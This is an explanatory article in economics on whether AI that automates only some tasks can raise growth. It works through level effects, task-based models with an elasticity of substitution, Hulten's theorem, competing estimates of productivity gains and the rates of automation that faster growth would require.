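# Can AI speed up economic growth if it automates only some tasks? Automating production compared with automating research

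## Growth rates, tasks and bottlenecks: the ideas the question rests on

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and use GDP per person to track living standards. Output can rise because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because the same people and machines produce more than before. Economists call output per combined unit of labour and capital total factor productivity (TFP). Better methods, products and organisation all raise it.

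Artificial intelligence (AI) might raise output by doing some of the work of producing goods and services. It might also do some of the work of research, so that better methods arrive sooner. AI currently does only part of the work in both areas, and economists disagree widely about how much this partial automation can raise growth. Understanding the disagreement requires a few ideas from growth economics, starting with the difference between higher income and faster income growth.

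### Levels and growth rates

In an economy where income per person is 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, a new technology might raise everyone's output by 20 per cent once and add nothing after that. Or it might raise the growth rate itself, to 3 per cent or even 10.

| | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2 per cent | 122 | 269 | 724 |
| Growth of 2 per cent, plus a one-off gain of 20 per cent | 146 | 323 | 869 |
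| Growth of 3 per cent | 134 | 438 | 1,922 |
| Growth of 10 per cent | 259 | 11,739 | 1,378,061 |

For the first 18 years, an economy with the one-off gain is richer than one that grows an extra percentage point a year. After a century, the faster-growing economy is more than twice as rich as the other.

Economists call the one-off gain a level effect. While it is arriving, it can look just like faster growth. If the 20 per cent gain arrives gradually over ten years, measured growth is nearly 4 per cent a year for that decade and then drops back to 2. In year five, nobody could tell from the growth figures alone that the drop was coming.

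*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a level effect. Light bulbs made workplaces brighter and safer, and productivity grew faster while firms were installing them, but the extra growth stopped once everyone had them. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because factories reorganised around it and the technology kept improving, so one level effect followed another. The compound microscope instead made research more productive, which sped up other inventions. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. However, their evidence is mostly qualitative (case studies, patents, what companies tell investors), and a resemblance to the dynamo is not enough to estimate how many percentage points of growth to expect.

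### A century and a half at 2 per cent

US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, from around $3,000 to more than $50,000 by 2014, in 2009 prices. Growth has been so steady that an economist who fitted a constant rate to the half-century before 1929 would have predicted 1987 income to within about 5 per cent.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones all arrived during those years without any lasting speed-up in growth. Computing is the most awkward case for anyone forecasting a speed-up. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but Jones notes that its users are not 100 million times more productive. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the managing editor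 of the journal that published Jones's essay takes this as a warning, and asks what a person in 1970 would have predicted on learning how cheap computing was about to become. Many would surely have expected an unrecognisable economy and mass redundancy, but growth stayed at about 2 per cent.

The warning deserves some weight, but not too much, because nobody can observe the same 150 years without the inventions. Charles Jones himself raises the possibility that the great ideas of the period kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might be the latest of them and only keep growth at 2 per cent for a while longer. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti ask what would have happened to US private business if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and people went on improving at their historical rates. By their estimate, 87 per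 cent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The number is rough because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks firms automated in which year, a measurement they themselves call heroic. But if it is even roughly right, the economy needed a continuing supply of newly automated tasks just to keep growing at the same pace, so steady growth is no sign that automation did little.

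Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, object to the choice of period. They argue that constant growth is itself a recent anomaly, that the world's growth rate clearly rose with the Industrial Revolution, and that there is no reason to insist it cannot rise again. A series that starts in 1870 leaves out that acceleration.

Earlier technologies each left people with a large part of the work. The American growth record is therefore decent evidence about partial automation but poor evidence about full automation, in which machines can do every task more cheaply than people can. Charles Jones accepts the record and still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

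### Production as a set of tasks

To explain why a 100-million-fold improvement in one input would do so little for the total, most economists who work on the problem begin by dividing production into tasks, the separate pieces of work that go into a good, a service or a research result. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, give reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history as examples. If a suitable machine exists for a task, firms choose the machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from the person to the machine, as when combine harvesters replaced threshing by hand and robots took over spot-welding in car plants.

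A job usually consists of many tasks, so automating one of them does not necessarily eliminate the job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read the scans. Today there are more radiologists and they earn more, which Charles Jones attributes to the other tasks they do.

What the whole economy gains from better machines depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), and it enters through a formula that nearly all the models share:

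Y = [ w₁·x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂·x₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + wₙ·xₙ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, x₁ is the amount of task 1 done, x₂ the amount of task 2, and so on. The weights w add up to one and reflect how much each task matters. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function. It takes an average of the task amounts, and σ determines which kind. A very large σ gives the ordinary average. As σ approaches one, the formula turns into the geometric average. When σ = 0.5 it gives the harmonic average, and as σ approaches zero, output depends only on the smallest amount.

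Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, illustrates this with two tasks of equal weight, one done by a machine and the other by a person. Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1 whichever kind of average is used. The machine then improves while the person's task stays at 1.

| σ | Kind of average | Output, machine 10 times better | Output, machine 100 times better | Output, machine infinitely better |
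|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Smallest value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | Geometric | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |
| Very large | Ordinary | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |

In the harmonic row, σ = 0.5, so both exponents in the formula equal −1 and output is 1 divided by (½ × 1/x + ½ × 1/1), where x is the output of the machine's task. As x grows, the term containing it shrinks towards zero, and total output approaches 1 divided by ½, which is 2. By the time the machine is ten times better, total output has already risen from 1 to about 1.8, and a further millionfold improvement would only bring it close to 2.

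When σ is below one, every task is essential, and a task that improves slowly limits total output however well the others go. Such a task is a bottleneck, which some authors call a weak link. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of development on the same idea and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones connect it with William Baumol's older observation that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheaper and people do not buy enough extra to compensate. A larger share of spending then goes to whatever is still expensive, and growth may depend, in their words, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

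The ceiling of 2 assumes that workers stay on their original tasks. If the two tasks began with equal numbers of workers and everyone on the automated task moved to the other, that task's output would also double, and the ceiling would rise to 4. The ceiling also depends on how far σ is below one. Without any movement of workers, the ceiling in the two-task example is 2 at σ = 0.5, 4 at σ = 0.67 and 512 at σ = 0.9. Evidence that tasks are complements therefore shows that a ceiling exists, but not that it is low.

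Evidence on σ is limited. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 for the whole economy but acknowledge that estimates range from below one to above one. Jones and Tonetti assume a lower value.

### What counts as an acceleration

People who forecast that AI will "accelerate growth" can mean very different things. Benjamin Jones sets the threshold for transformative AI at a tenfold rise in the rate of progress, because the Industrial Revolution raised growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its rate in the centuries before 1700. A tenfold rise would take growth in US income per person from about 2 per cent a year to about 20. He also describes a much milder case, in which growth would rise to 1.2 to 1.5 times its current rate, or between 2.4 and 3 per cent a year.

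The milder case, in which growth rises only modestly, is easy to underrate. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year, roughly the pace since 1870, with 2.6 per cent. Over 150 years, the slower rate multiplies living standards by about 15 and the faster one by nearly 50. The change would not feel dramatic in any single decade, but by the end people would be about three times richer than under the slower rate.

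Most current forecasts are for a modest rise in growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median answer in every group was GDP growth of 2.5 per cent a year by 2030, against a standard medium-run forecast of 2.0. Asked to assume rapid AI progress, experts said around 4 per cent. Disagreement among experts came mostly from their views on how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from their views on how soon it would exist.

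Korinek and colleagues cover a wider range of outcomes but don't assign probabilities to them. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP grows by 15 per cent a year. Their model stops in 2030, so it doesn't show whether growth would continue at that pace or slow once a very large level effect was complete.

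Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), use "explosive growth" to mean growth that is faster than exponential, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a version in which the rate rises without bound but is finite at every date from one in which output becomes infinite by a particular date. The second version arises if, for example, growth starts at 2 per cent a year and rises in proportion to income. After 25 years income has doubled and growth is 4 per cent. After 40 years income is five times its starting level and growth is 10 per cent. In year 50 the equation gives infinite income. No real economy would get there, because something the equation leaves out, such as land or energy, would have to limit growth first. A result of this kind is therefore best read as a claim that growth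 speeds up sharply until it reaches such a limit.

### Two routes

AI can raise aggregate output by automating tasks in production or in research and development. In production, it answers customers, drafts contracts or drives lorries, and the economy gets more from the people and machines it has. In research, the gain comes later, as firms use new ideas to raise their productivity. Research is only around 3 per cent of the economy by Benjamin Jones's figure, but one good idea can improve production throughout the economy and can also make the next idea easier to find.

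Models disagree about whether any acceleration in growth must come from automating research. In a simple simulation by Davidson, Korinek and colleagues, fully automating software research, along with 5 per cent of research in other fields, sends growth to infinity within six years. In a different model, Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. They leave out some of the feedback from research to further automation, and regard their figure as probably a lower bound. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, and that automating research might not.

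Those last results concern full automation, but the nearer prospect is that people keep some of the tasks in both production and research. How does AI affect output when it takes over only part of production, part of research, or part of each? When do the remaining human tasks limit the gain to a one-time rise in output, and what would have to be true for growth to speed up?

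## The one-off gain from automating a fixed set of production tasks

An AI system that automates a fixed set of production tasks has a level effect, meaning that it raises output once without permanently raising the growth rate. The size of the gain depends on the share of the economy's spending that goes on those tasks and on how much AI lowers their cost. If the savings are large, it also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

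### Cost share times cost saving

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in a competitive economy, a small saving on a task raises TFP by the task's share of total costs multiplied by the saving. If a task accounts for 5 per cent of all spending and AI does it 20 per cent more cheaply, the economy saves 1 per cent of its costs and can make about 1 per cent more with the same people and machines. Firms will also rearrange their work around the cheaper task, but a small rearrangement gains them almost nothing because they had already arranged it about as well as they could. The rule therefore does not include σ.

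Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied Hulten's theorem to AI in 2024. He multiplied four numbers: the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, the fraction of those tasks in which firms would find AI profitable, the saving in labour costs where they used it, and labour's share of the cost of the tasks. The result was a TFP gain of about 0.7 per cent after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept his formula, changed three of the four numbers and got a gain almost ten times as large.

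| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Range that Aghion and Bunel consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Fraction of these where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain, percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

All three numbers contribute to the gap. Aghion and Bunel's first number is three times Acemoglu's, their second is about twice his, and their third is one and a half times his. The total gap is the product of these ratios.

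The 19.9 per cent comes from researchers who rated whether a language model could greatly shorten each task. The 60 per cent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The 60 per cent is a share of tasks, not of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the two shares are similar.

The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision that estimated the share of visual tasks US firms could profitably automate with AI at current prices. Aghion and Bunel point out that prices will change. If computing costs keep falling by 22 per cent a year, the share will reach about half within ten years.

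Acemoglu estimated the saving in labour costs by averaging the results of two trials, one with customer-service staff and one with analysts. Aghion and Bunel added a third trial, in which programmers' productivity rose by 56 per cent. Acemoglu had left it out because the programming task was so narrow.

All of these trials used AI tools from 2023 or earlier, so both estimates are dated, and adoption since then can be checked. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14 per cent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, and assume that people used it for about a tenth of the work within them. This implies that people used AI for roughly 1.4 per cent of all work. Acemoglu's first two numbers imply 4.6 per cent by 2034. The one-tenth figure is a rough estimate from business surveys, but unless it is far too high, adoption would have to slow soon for his forecast to be right. His estimate of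 the gain has changed little. In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported it as roughly 0.55 per cent over the next decade.

### Estimates since 2024

Most later estimates are closer to Aghion and Bunel's. Economists at the OECD, a research body whose members are mostly rich countries, have revised theirs repeatedly. They published their first estimates in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) and extended the method to the G7 countries in 2025, with results that depend on how fast firms adopt AI. A policy brief from SUERF, a European network of financial economists, summarises that work. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) then projected gains separately for 65 US industries to test whether the shift in spending that Baumol described would hold back the total, and found that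 it would do so only slightly.

Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his co-authors start from investment instead of tasks. They estimate how much recent trends in spending on software, data and research would add to growth if they continued. Haskel presented the results in 2026 at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

| | Measure | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Miracle or Myth?* | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
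| SUERF, US and UK | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
| SUERF, Italy and Japan | Labour productivity | 0.2–0.8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US | TFP | Up to 0.9 |
| Haskel at MS2Discovery, US | Labour productivity | Up to 1 |
| Haskel at MS2Discovery, Europe | Labour productivity | About 0.3 |

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, tends to rise by more than TFP because firms that gain from a new technology also buy more equipment, which lets their workers produce more.

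The AI company Anthropic can study people's conversations with its Claude models, a source that academic economists lack. In November 2025, its researchers had Claude estimate how long the tasks in a sample of these conversations would have taken without AI. They weighted the time savings by wages and estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, assuming the models did not improve.

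Two months later Anthropic (2026) revised the figure of 1.8 points. Claude often fails at tasks, and when the researchers scaled the saving on each task by Claude's success rate on that task, the gain fell to 1.2 points for the chat product and 1.0 for business customers who connect Claude to their own software. They also dropped the assumption that savings on different tasks add up, since a teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. With σ = 0.5 among the tasks of each occupation, the gain fell from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9, or between 0.6 and 0.8 after also allowing for failures. With σ = 1.5, which lets workers concentrate on whatever AI speeds up most, it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6.

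The choice of which tasks to count creates an even larger uncertainty. The researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. According to a footnote, including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would have raised the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 percentage points a year. They chose the higher cut-off because it reproduced their November result, so the agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. The 1.8 figure is best read as one estimate within a wide range.

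Korinek and colleagues (whose paper Anthropic also published) use scenarios that cover most of this range and go beyond it. In the middle one, by the start of 2030 AI affects 30 per cent of the economy's tasks, people use it for 40 per cent of the work within them, and it cuts the cost of that work by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 per cent. Labour's share of income is 0.6, so Hulten's theorem gives

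0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

or a TFP gain of about 3 per cent. The exact solution of their model is 2.9 per cent, so the simple rule still works well for changes of this size. GDP rises by considerably more, 8.3 per cent. Machines take over work from people, which draws in extra investment, and the displaced workers who find other jobs add to output there. In the modest scenario GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and in the extreme one 32 per cent higher.

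### When the automated tasks cost nothing

Hulten's rule fails for very large savings because it holds a task's share of costs fixed. If σ is below one, the share shrinks as the task gets cheaper, so each further saving raises output by less. To find the upper limit on the gain, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines become infinitely productive at the automated tasks and nothing else changes.

Their result follows from the constant-elasticity formula for output in a few steps. Raising both sides of that formula to the power (σ−1)/σ turns it into a plain sum:

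Y^((σ−1)/σ) = A + B

Here A contains the terms for the tasks that AI will take over and B the terms for all the others. In competitive markets, a task's share of total spending equals its share of this sum. If the automated tasks have a cost share of s, the other tasks have a share of 1−s, and therefore

B = (1−s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ)

Now let the amount of each automated task become infinite. With σ below one the exponent is negative, and infinity raised to a negative power is zero. A disappears and only B is left. Writing Y′ for the new level of output,

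Y′^((σ−1)/σ) = (1−s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) and dividing by Y gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The size of the gain thus depends only on s and σ.

Language models are good at writing software, so software is a natural first case. Jones and Tonetti put its share of GDP at about 2 per cent. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, so an unlimited supply of free software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 per cent, which is about one ordinary year of growth. The 2 per cent share is roughly that of the software publishing industry, so it leaves out the many programmers who work for banks, retailers and other firms. If the true share were twice as large, the gain would still be only about 4 per cent.

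Automating cognitive work would raise output much more. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work someone could do remotely with a computer, which makes s one-third. Output then rises by 50 per cent at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, it rises by about 19 per cent (they print 18), and at σ = 0.75 output more than triples. A larger s would raise these gains. Korinek and colleagues class 62 per cent of American workers as cognitive, which with a labour share of 60 per cent would make s about 0.37 if those workers earned average wages. The gain at σ = 0.5 would then be about 60 per cent.

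In the slides for a January talk on *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used σ = 0.5 and reported the 50 per cent estimate. By March they had switched to σ = 0.3, and their estimate for the same event was less than half as large, although nothing about AI had changed.

Even the 50 per cent gain would be, according to the slides, "still only one-time level effect". If it arrived over ten years, growth would be about 4 percentage points a year higher for that decade and then return to its old rate, unless AI had begun automating new tasks by then.

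### Where the freed workers and machines go

Like the ceiling of 2 in the earlier two-task example, these results assume that the amount of every other task stays at its old level. In effect, they assume that the accountants and programmers whose work is automated stop working instead of moving to other tasks.

Suppose instead that they move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the people already doing them. The remaining tasks used to employ a fraction 1−s of the economy's resources, and now they have all of them, so the amount of each rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). Total output rises by that factor as well, on top of the gain already worked out. Multiplying the two adds one to the exponent, and σ/(1−σ) + 1 is 1/(1−σ):

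Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti have the same exponent in another part of their paper, where automation concentrates a given number of workers on fewer tasks.

| σ | Software (s = 2%), resources stay idle | Software, resources move | Cognitive work (s = 1/3), resources stay idle | Cognitive work, resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
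| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

At low values of σ, moving the workers matters more than the free cognitive work itself. With σ = 0.3, the gain is 19 per cent if the workers don't move and 78 per cent if they do. When tasks are hard to replace with one another, extra workers help the economy most on the tasks that AI can't do.

Displaced workers may take time to move into other kinds of work, since an analyst can't become an electrician in a week. Korinek and colleagues found that, among unemployed Americans from cognitive occupations who found work between 2010 and 2019, only 19 per cent took a job outside that group. The move might be harder still in a mass displacement, with many people competing for openings that do not yet exist. The smaller exponent is therefore a fair guide to the first few years and the larger one to the long run. Neither allows for the additional investment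 that a richer economy would make, which would raise output further.

As in the two-task example, most of the gain comes well before productivity becomes infinite. With σ = 0.5 and resources free to move, raising productivity tenfold in a third of the economy's tasks raises output by 68 per cent. A hundredfold rise in productivity in those tasks raises output by 104 per cent, and infinite productivity would raise it by 125 per cent. Most of the result therefore holds even if AI never becomes perfect at cognitive work.

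### How well one task can replace another

The size of the gain depends heavily on σ, but few researchers have measured σ for tasks directly. Most have estimated a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how far firms shift from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines.

Jones and Tonetti argue that the estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labour sets an upper limit on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms use a little less of the tasks that people do, and they also automate some of those tasks. The capital-labour estimates include both responses, but σ includes only the first, so it should be smaller.

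They cite three sets of estimates. Gechert and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of earlier studies and argued for an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) found values between 0.5 and 0.7. Young (2025) used US industry data to fit a production function in which firms combine capital, labour and goods bought from other firms, and got about 0.4 to 0.5. If these figures are upper limits on σ, 0.3 is a reasonable assumption, but the gain from automation depends heavily on it. Automating the cognitive third of the economy raises output by 19 per cent if σ is 0.3 and by 158 per cent if σ is 0.7, even if the freed workers stay idle.

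Estimates of substitution between occupations are closer to what we want to know about tasks, but they are less consistent. Korinek and colleagues base their value of 0.5 on Humlum (2019), who estimated substitution among three broad groups of occupations. They also cite Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019) as an example of occupational estimates above one, which would mean there is no ceiling on the gain from automation.

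The history of computers provides a more direct test. If σ is below one, computers' share of spending should have shrunk as they became cheaper. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. This is probably the best evidence for a low σ, because computers are the technology most like AI and their price fell enormously.

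Some researchers doubt that estimates for machinery in general carry over to digital technology. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian used data on nine European countries from 1996 to 2020 and separated computers, communications equipment and intellectual property such as software from traditional capital. Jerbashian found that traditional capital complemented labour, as in most earlier work, while digital and intellectual-property capital substituted for it. The elasticity of substitution between labour and digital and intellectual-property capital was above one, rising until 2008 and falling afterwards.

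This doesn't show that σ is above one. Software may replace workers easily because firms keep handing tasks over to it, even though the tasks themselves remain hard to do without. But it weakens Jones and Tonetti's argument for 0.3, because an upper limit above one rules out very little.

Economists estimate elasticities from moderate changes in wages and prices, then use them to predict what happens when the price of a third of all work falls to zero. The constant-elasticity formula assumes that substitution stays equally easy throughout that fall. Over a few decades, firms might redesign products and services to need less of whatever remains scarce, which would make the true gain larger than the formula predicts. But they might also use up the easy substitutions first, which would make it smaller. Historical data can't settle this, because no price has ever fallen that far across so much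 of the economy. A σ between 0.3 and 0.7 looks like a reasonable working range, though the true value could lie outside it.

### American productivity up to late 2026

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But quarterly rates vary a lot, and the bureau's preliminary figure for that quarter was 3.6 per cent.

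Productivity growth looks less remarkable over longer periods. Output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent over the year to that quarter. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous twelve years but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. So productivity growth has recovered from a weak spell, and part of the recovery came before generative AI was in wide use.

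Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies technology and productivity, argues that the US economy is moving from an investment phase of AI into a "harvest" phase, in which the earlier effort begins to produce gains. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. Revised data had just lowered the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. He may be right, but slow hiring alongside steady output growth does not show that AI was the cause. Productivity growth over the latest year was also slightly below his figure for 2025, so any take-off had not accelerated.

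Spending on AI makes the figures harder to interpret. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts towards GDP straight away, even if the data centre never helps anyone work faster. Imported chips also count as investment, but statisticians subtract them again as imports. Once the servers are running, workers have more capital, which can raise output per hour even if their methods haven't improved. TFP would separate better methods from additional equipment, but the bureau's quarterly release covers only output per hour. A strong quarter might therefore come from building AI, using it or something else.

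Nobody has yet convincingly isolated AI's contribution to national productivity figures. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he keeps updating, Alex Imas finds the benefits documented mostly in studies of particular tasks and firms. He considers it too early for the effects of AI agents such as Claude Code to show up in the national figures.

Another way to estimate AI's effect on TFP is to apply Hulten's theorem to task-level data. Korinek and colleagues estimated that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of tasks and a tenth of the work within them, with a cost saving of between 0.30 and 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying these figures by labour's share of 0.6 implies that AI had raised TFP by a total of between 0.25 and 0.4 per cent since 2024, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year. By comparison, the bureau revised its growth rate for a single quarter by 1.3 percentage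 points.

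## When automating production raises the growth rate

If AI automates some tasks and then no more, the machines doing those tasks may keep improving for decades, but their effect on the growth rate will fade if σ is below one.

### Why a fixed set of tasks stops adding to growth

Hulten's rule gives the contribution of better machines to growth in any one year. Suppose the automated tasks start with a third of all costs, σ is 0.5, the workers on other tasks stay where they are, and the machines become 10 per cent more productive every year. In the first year the machines add 3.3 percentage points to growth. After ten years the automated tasks have become so cheap that their share of costs has halved, and the machines add 1.6 points. They add 0.7 points after 20 years and 0.3 after 30.

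This is the shift in spending that Baumol described, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease.

Dominic Coey (2025) warns against concluding that such an economy has barely changed. In his simplest example, people want houses and computer code in equal amounts, and only coding becomes more productive. Half the workers start in each industry. As coding speeds up, workers move into building, until almost everyone builds houses and the economy makes twice as much of both goods. Growth is then close to zero, but people are twice as rich. If they are willing to swap some housing for code (σ = 0.5), they end up four times as rich.

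Coey is right that a low final growth rate is a poor measure of how much people have gained. But those gains counted as growth when they occurred. A fourfold rise over 50 years averages 2.8 per cent a year. Coey accepts that cumulative growth over the whole period is a more reasonable guide to living standards, though he notes that this works only if people at every income level would divide their spending in the same way. Official statistics can also miss improvements in quality and entirely new goods. He gives the example of lighting, where the economist William Nordhaus found enormous gains that mostly never appeared in GDP. So many industries can make spectacular progress despite cost disease, and GDP may understate that progress, but cost disease still stops a fixed set of automated tasks from raising growth permanently.

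The boost to growth does not fade if σ equals one. In a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998, cost shares stay constant however cheap a task becomes, and long-run growth in output per worker is g/(1−a), where g is the rate of general technological progress and a is the automated share of tasks. With g at 1.2 per cent, automating half of all tasks instead of a third permanently raises growth from 1.8 to 2.4 per cent, because more of each year's extra output goes into machines, which then produce more output. Aghion and colleagues point out that, under this model, growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as automation advanced. Both were fairly stable in the twentieth-century United States, which is a reason to prefer a σ below one.

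### Automation as better labour

Aghion and colleagues get lasting growth with σ below one by letting the automated set keep expanding. In their model machines do a fraction b of all tasks and people do the rest. There are K machines and L workers, and a machine does as much of an automated task as a worker would. Firms spread both evenly, so each automated task gets K/b machines and each human task gets L/(1−b) workers. The constant-elasticity formula for output becomes

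Y = [ b·(K/b)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−b)·(L/(1−b))^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Collecting the terms that contain b gives

Y = [ (M·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (N·L)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where M = (1/b)^(1/(1−σ)) and N = (1/(1−b))^(1/(1−σ)).

M multiplies the number of machines and N multiplies the number of workers, so changing M or N has the same effect on output as changing the productivity of machines or workers. Automation raises b, which raises N and lowers M. It therefore affects output in the same way as making workers more productive and machines less productive, which is the opposite of what most people would guess.

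Suppose σ = 0.5 and automation rises from half of all tasks to three-quarters. The same workers are now spread over half as many tasks, so each human task gets twice the labour. There are also half as many slow tasks lowering the average. The two effects multiply, so N rises from 4 to 16, as if every worker had become four times as productive. Machines must cover more tasks, so M falls from 4 to about 1.8. In an economy with ten machines per worker, output per worker rises from 3.6 to 8.4 units.

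With only one machine per worker, the same step would lower output from 2 units to 1.6, so firms would not take it. Automation raises output only while each automated task has more machines than each human task has workers, because the gain comes from replacing a scarce input with an abundant one.

If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, N grows at a constant rate and the economy can grow steadily without any other kind of progress. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues that starts with no automation, capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third and stays there. Labour still earns about two-thirds of income even as the share of tasks done by people falls towards zero, because the remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

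When the machines also improve, automated tasks become cheaper and capital's share shrinks, while further automation enlarges that share. Aghion and colleagues show that growth speeds up if technology improves at a steady pace and automation goes just fast enough to hold the share constant. They have no theory of how fast automation will go, and say that economists don't yet know enough to choose one.

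### How fast human tasks have to disappear

The model yields a simple rule for the growth rate. In competitive markets labour's share of income equals (N·L/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). If that share is stable, N·L/Y must be stable too, so output per worker, Y/L, grows at the same rate as N. Let x be the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. Then 1−b shrinks at rate x, and N grows at x/(1−σ). People may also get better at the tasks they keep, which adds to growth one for one:

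growth in output per worker ≈ growth in labour's own productivity + x/(1−σ)

Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 per cent a year, which they chose "via introspection" to be consistent with their data. With that figure and σ = 0.3, growth of 2 per cent a year requires an x of about 1 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent a year requires an x of about 6.7 per cent.

| σ | x needed for 2% growth | x needed for 3% growth | x needed for 10% growth | x needed for 20% growth |
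|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35% | 2.25% | 8.55% | 17.55% |
| 0.3 | 1.05% | 1.75% | 6.65% | 13.65% |
| 0.5 | 0.75% | 1.25% | 4.75% | 9.75% |
| 0.7 | 0.45% | 0.75% | 2.85% | 5.85% |

At σ = 0.3, an economy growing at 2 per cent automates half of its remaining human tasks every 66 years. At 10 per cent growth, it automates half of them about every ten years, and it has to keep up that pace as the remaining tasks get harder to automate. If a burst of automation used up the easy tasks and then slowed, growth would be faster for a few years and then return to its old rate.

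Growth could also come from the other term. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti assume each task is done either by a machine or by a person, whereas people often work on a task with AI. If AI tools made people 3 per cent better each year at the tasks they keep, 10 per cent growth would need an x of only 4.9 per cent at σ = 0.3. Coey also expects companies to aim their research at whichever tasks are holding output back, because that research would be the most profitable. Both points are reasonable, but he does not estimate the size of either effect.

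### Automation and American growth since 1950

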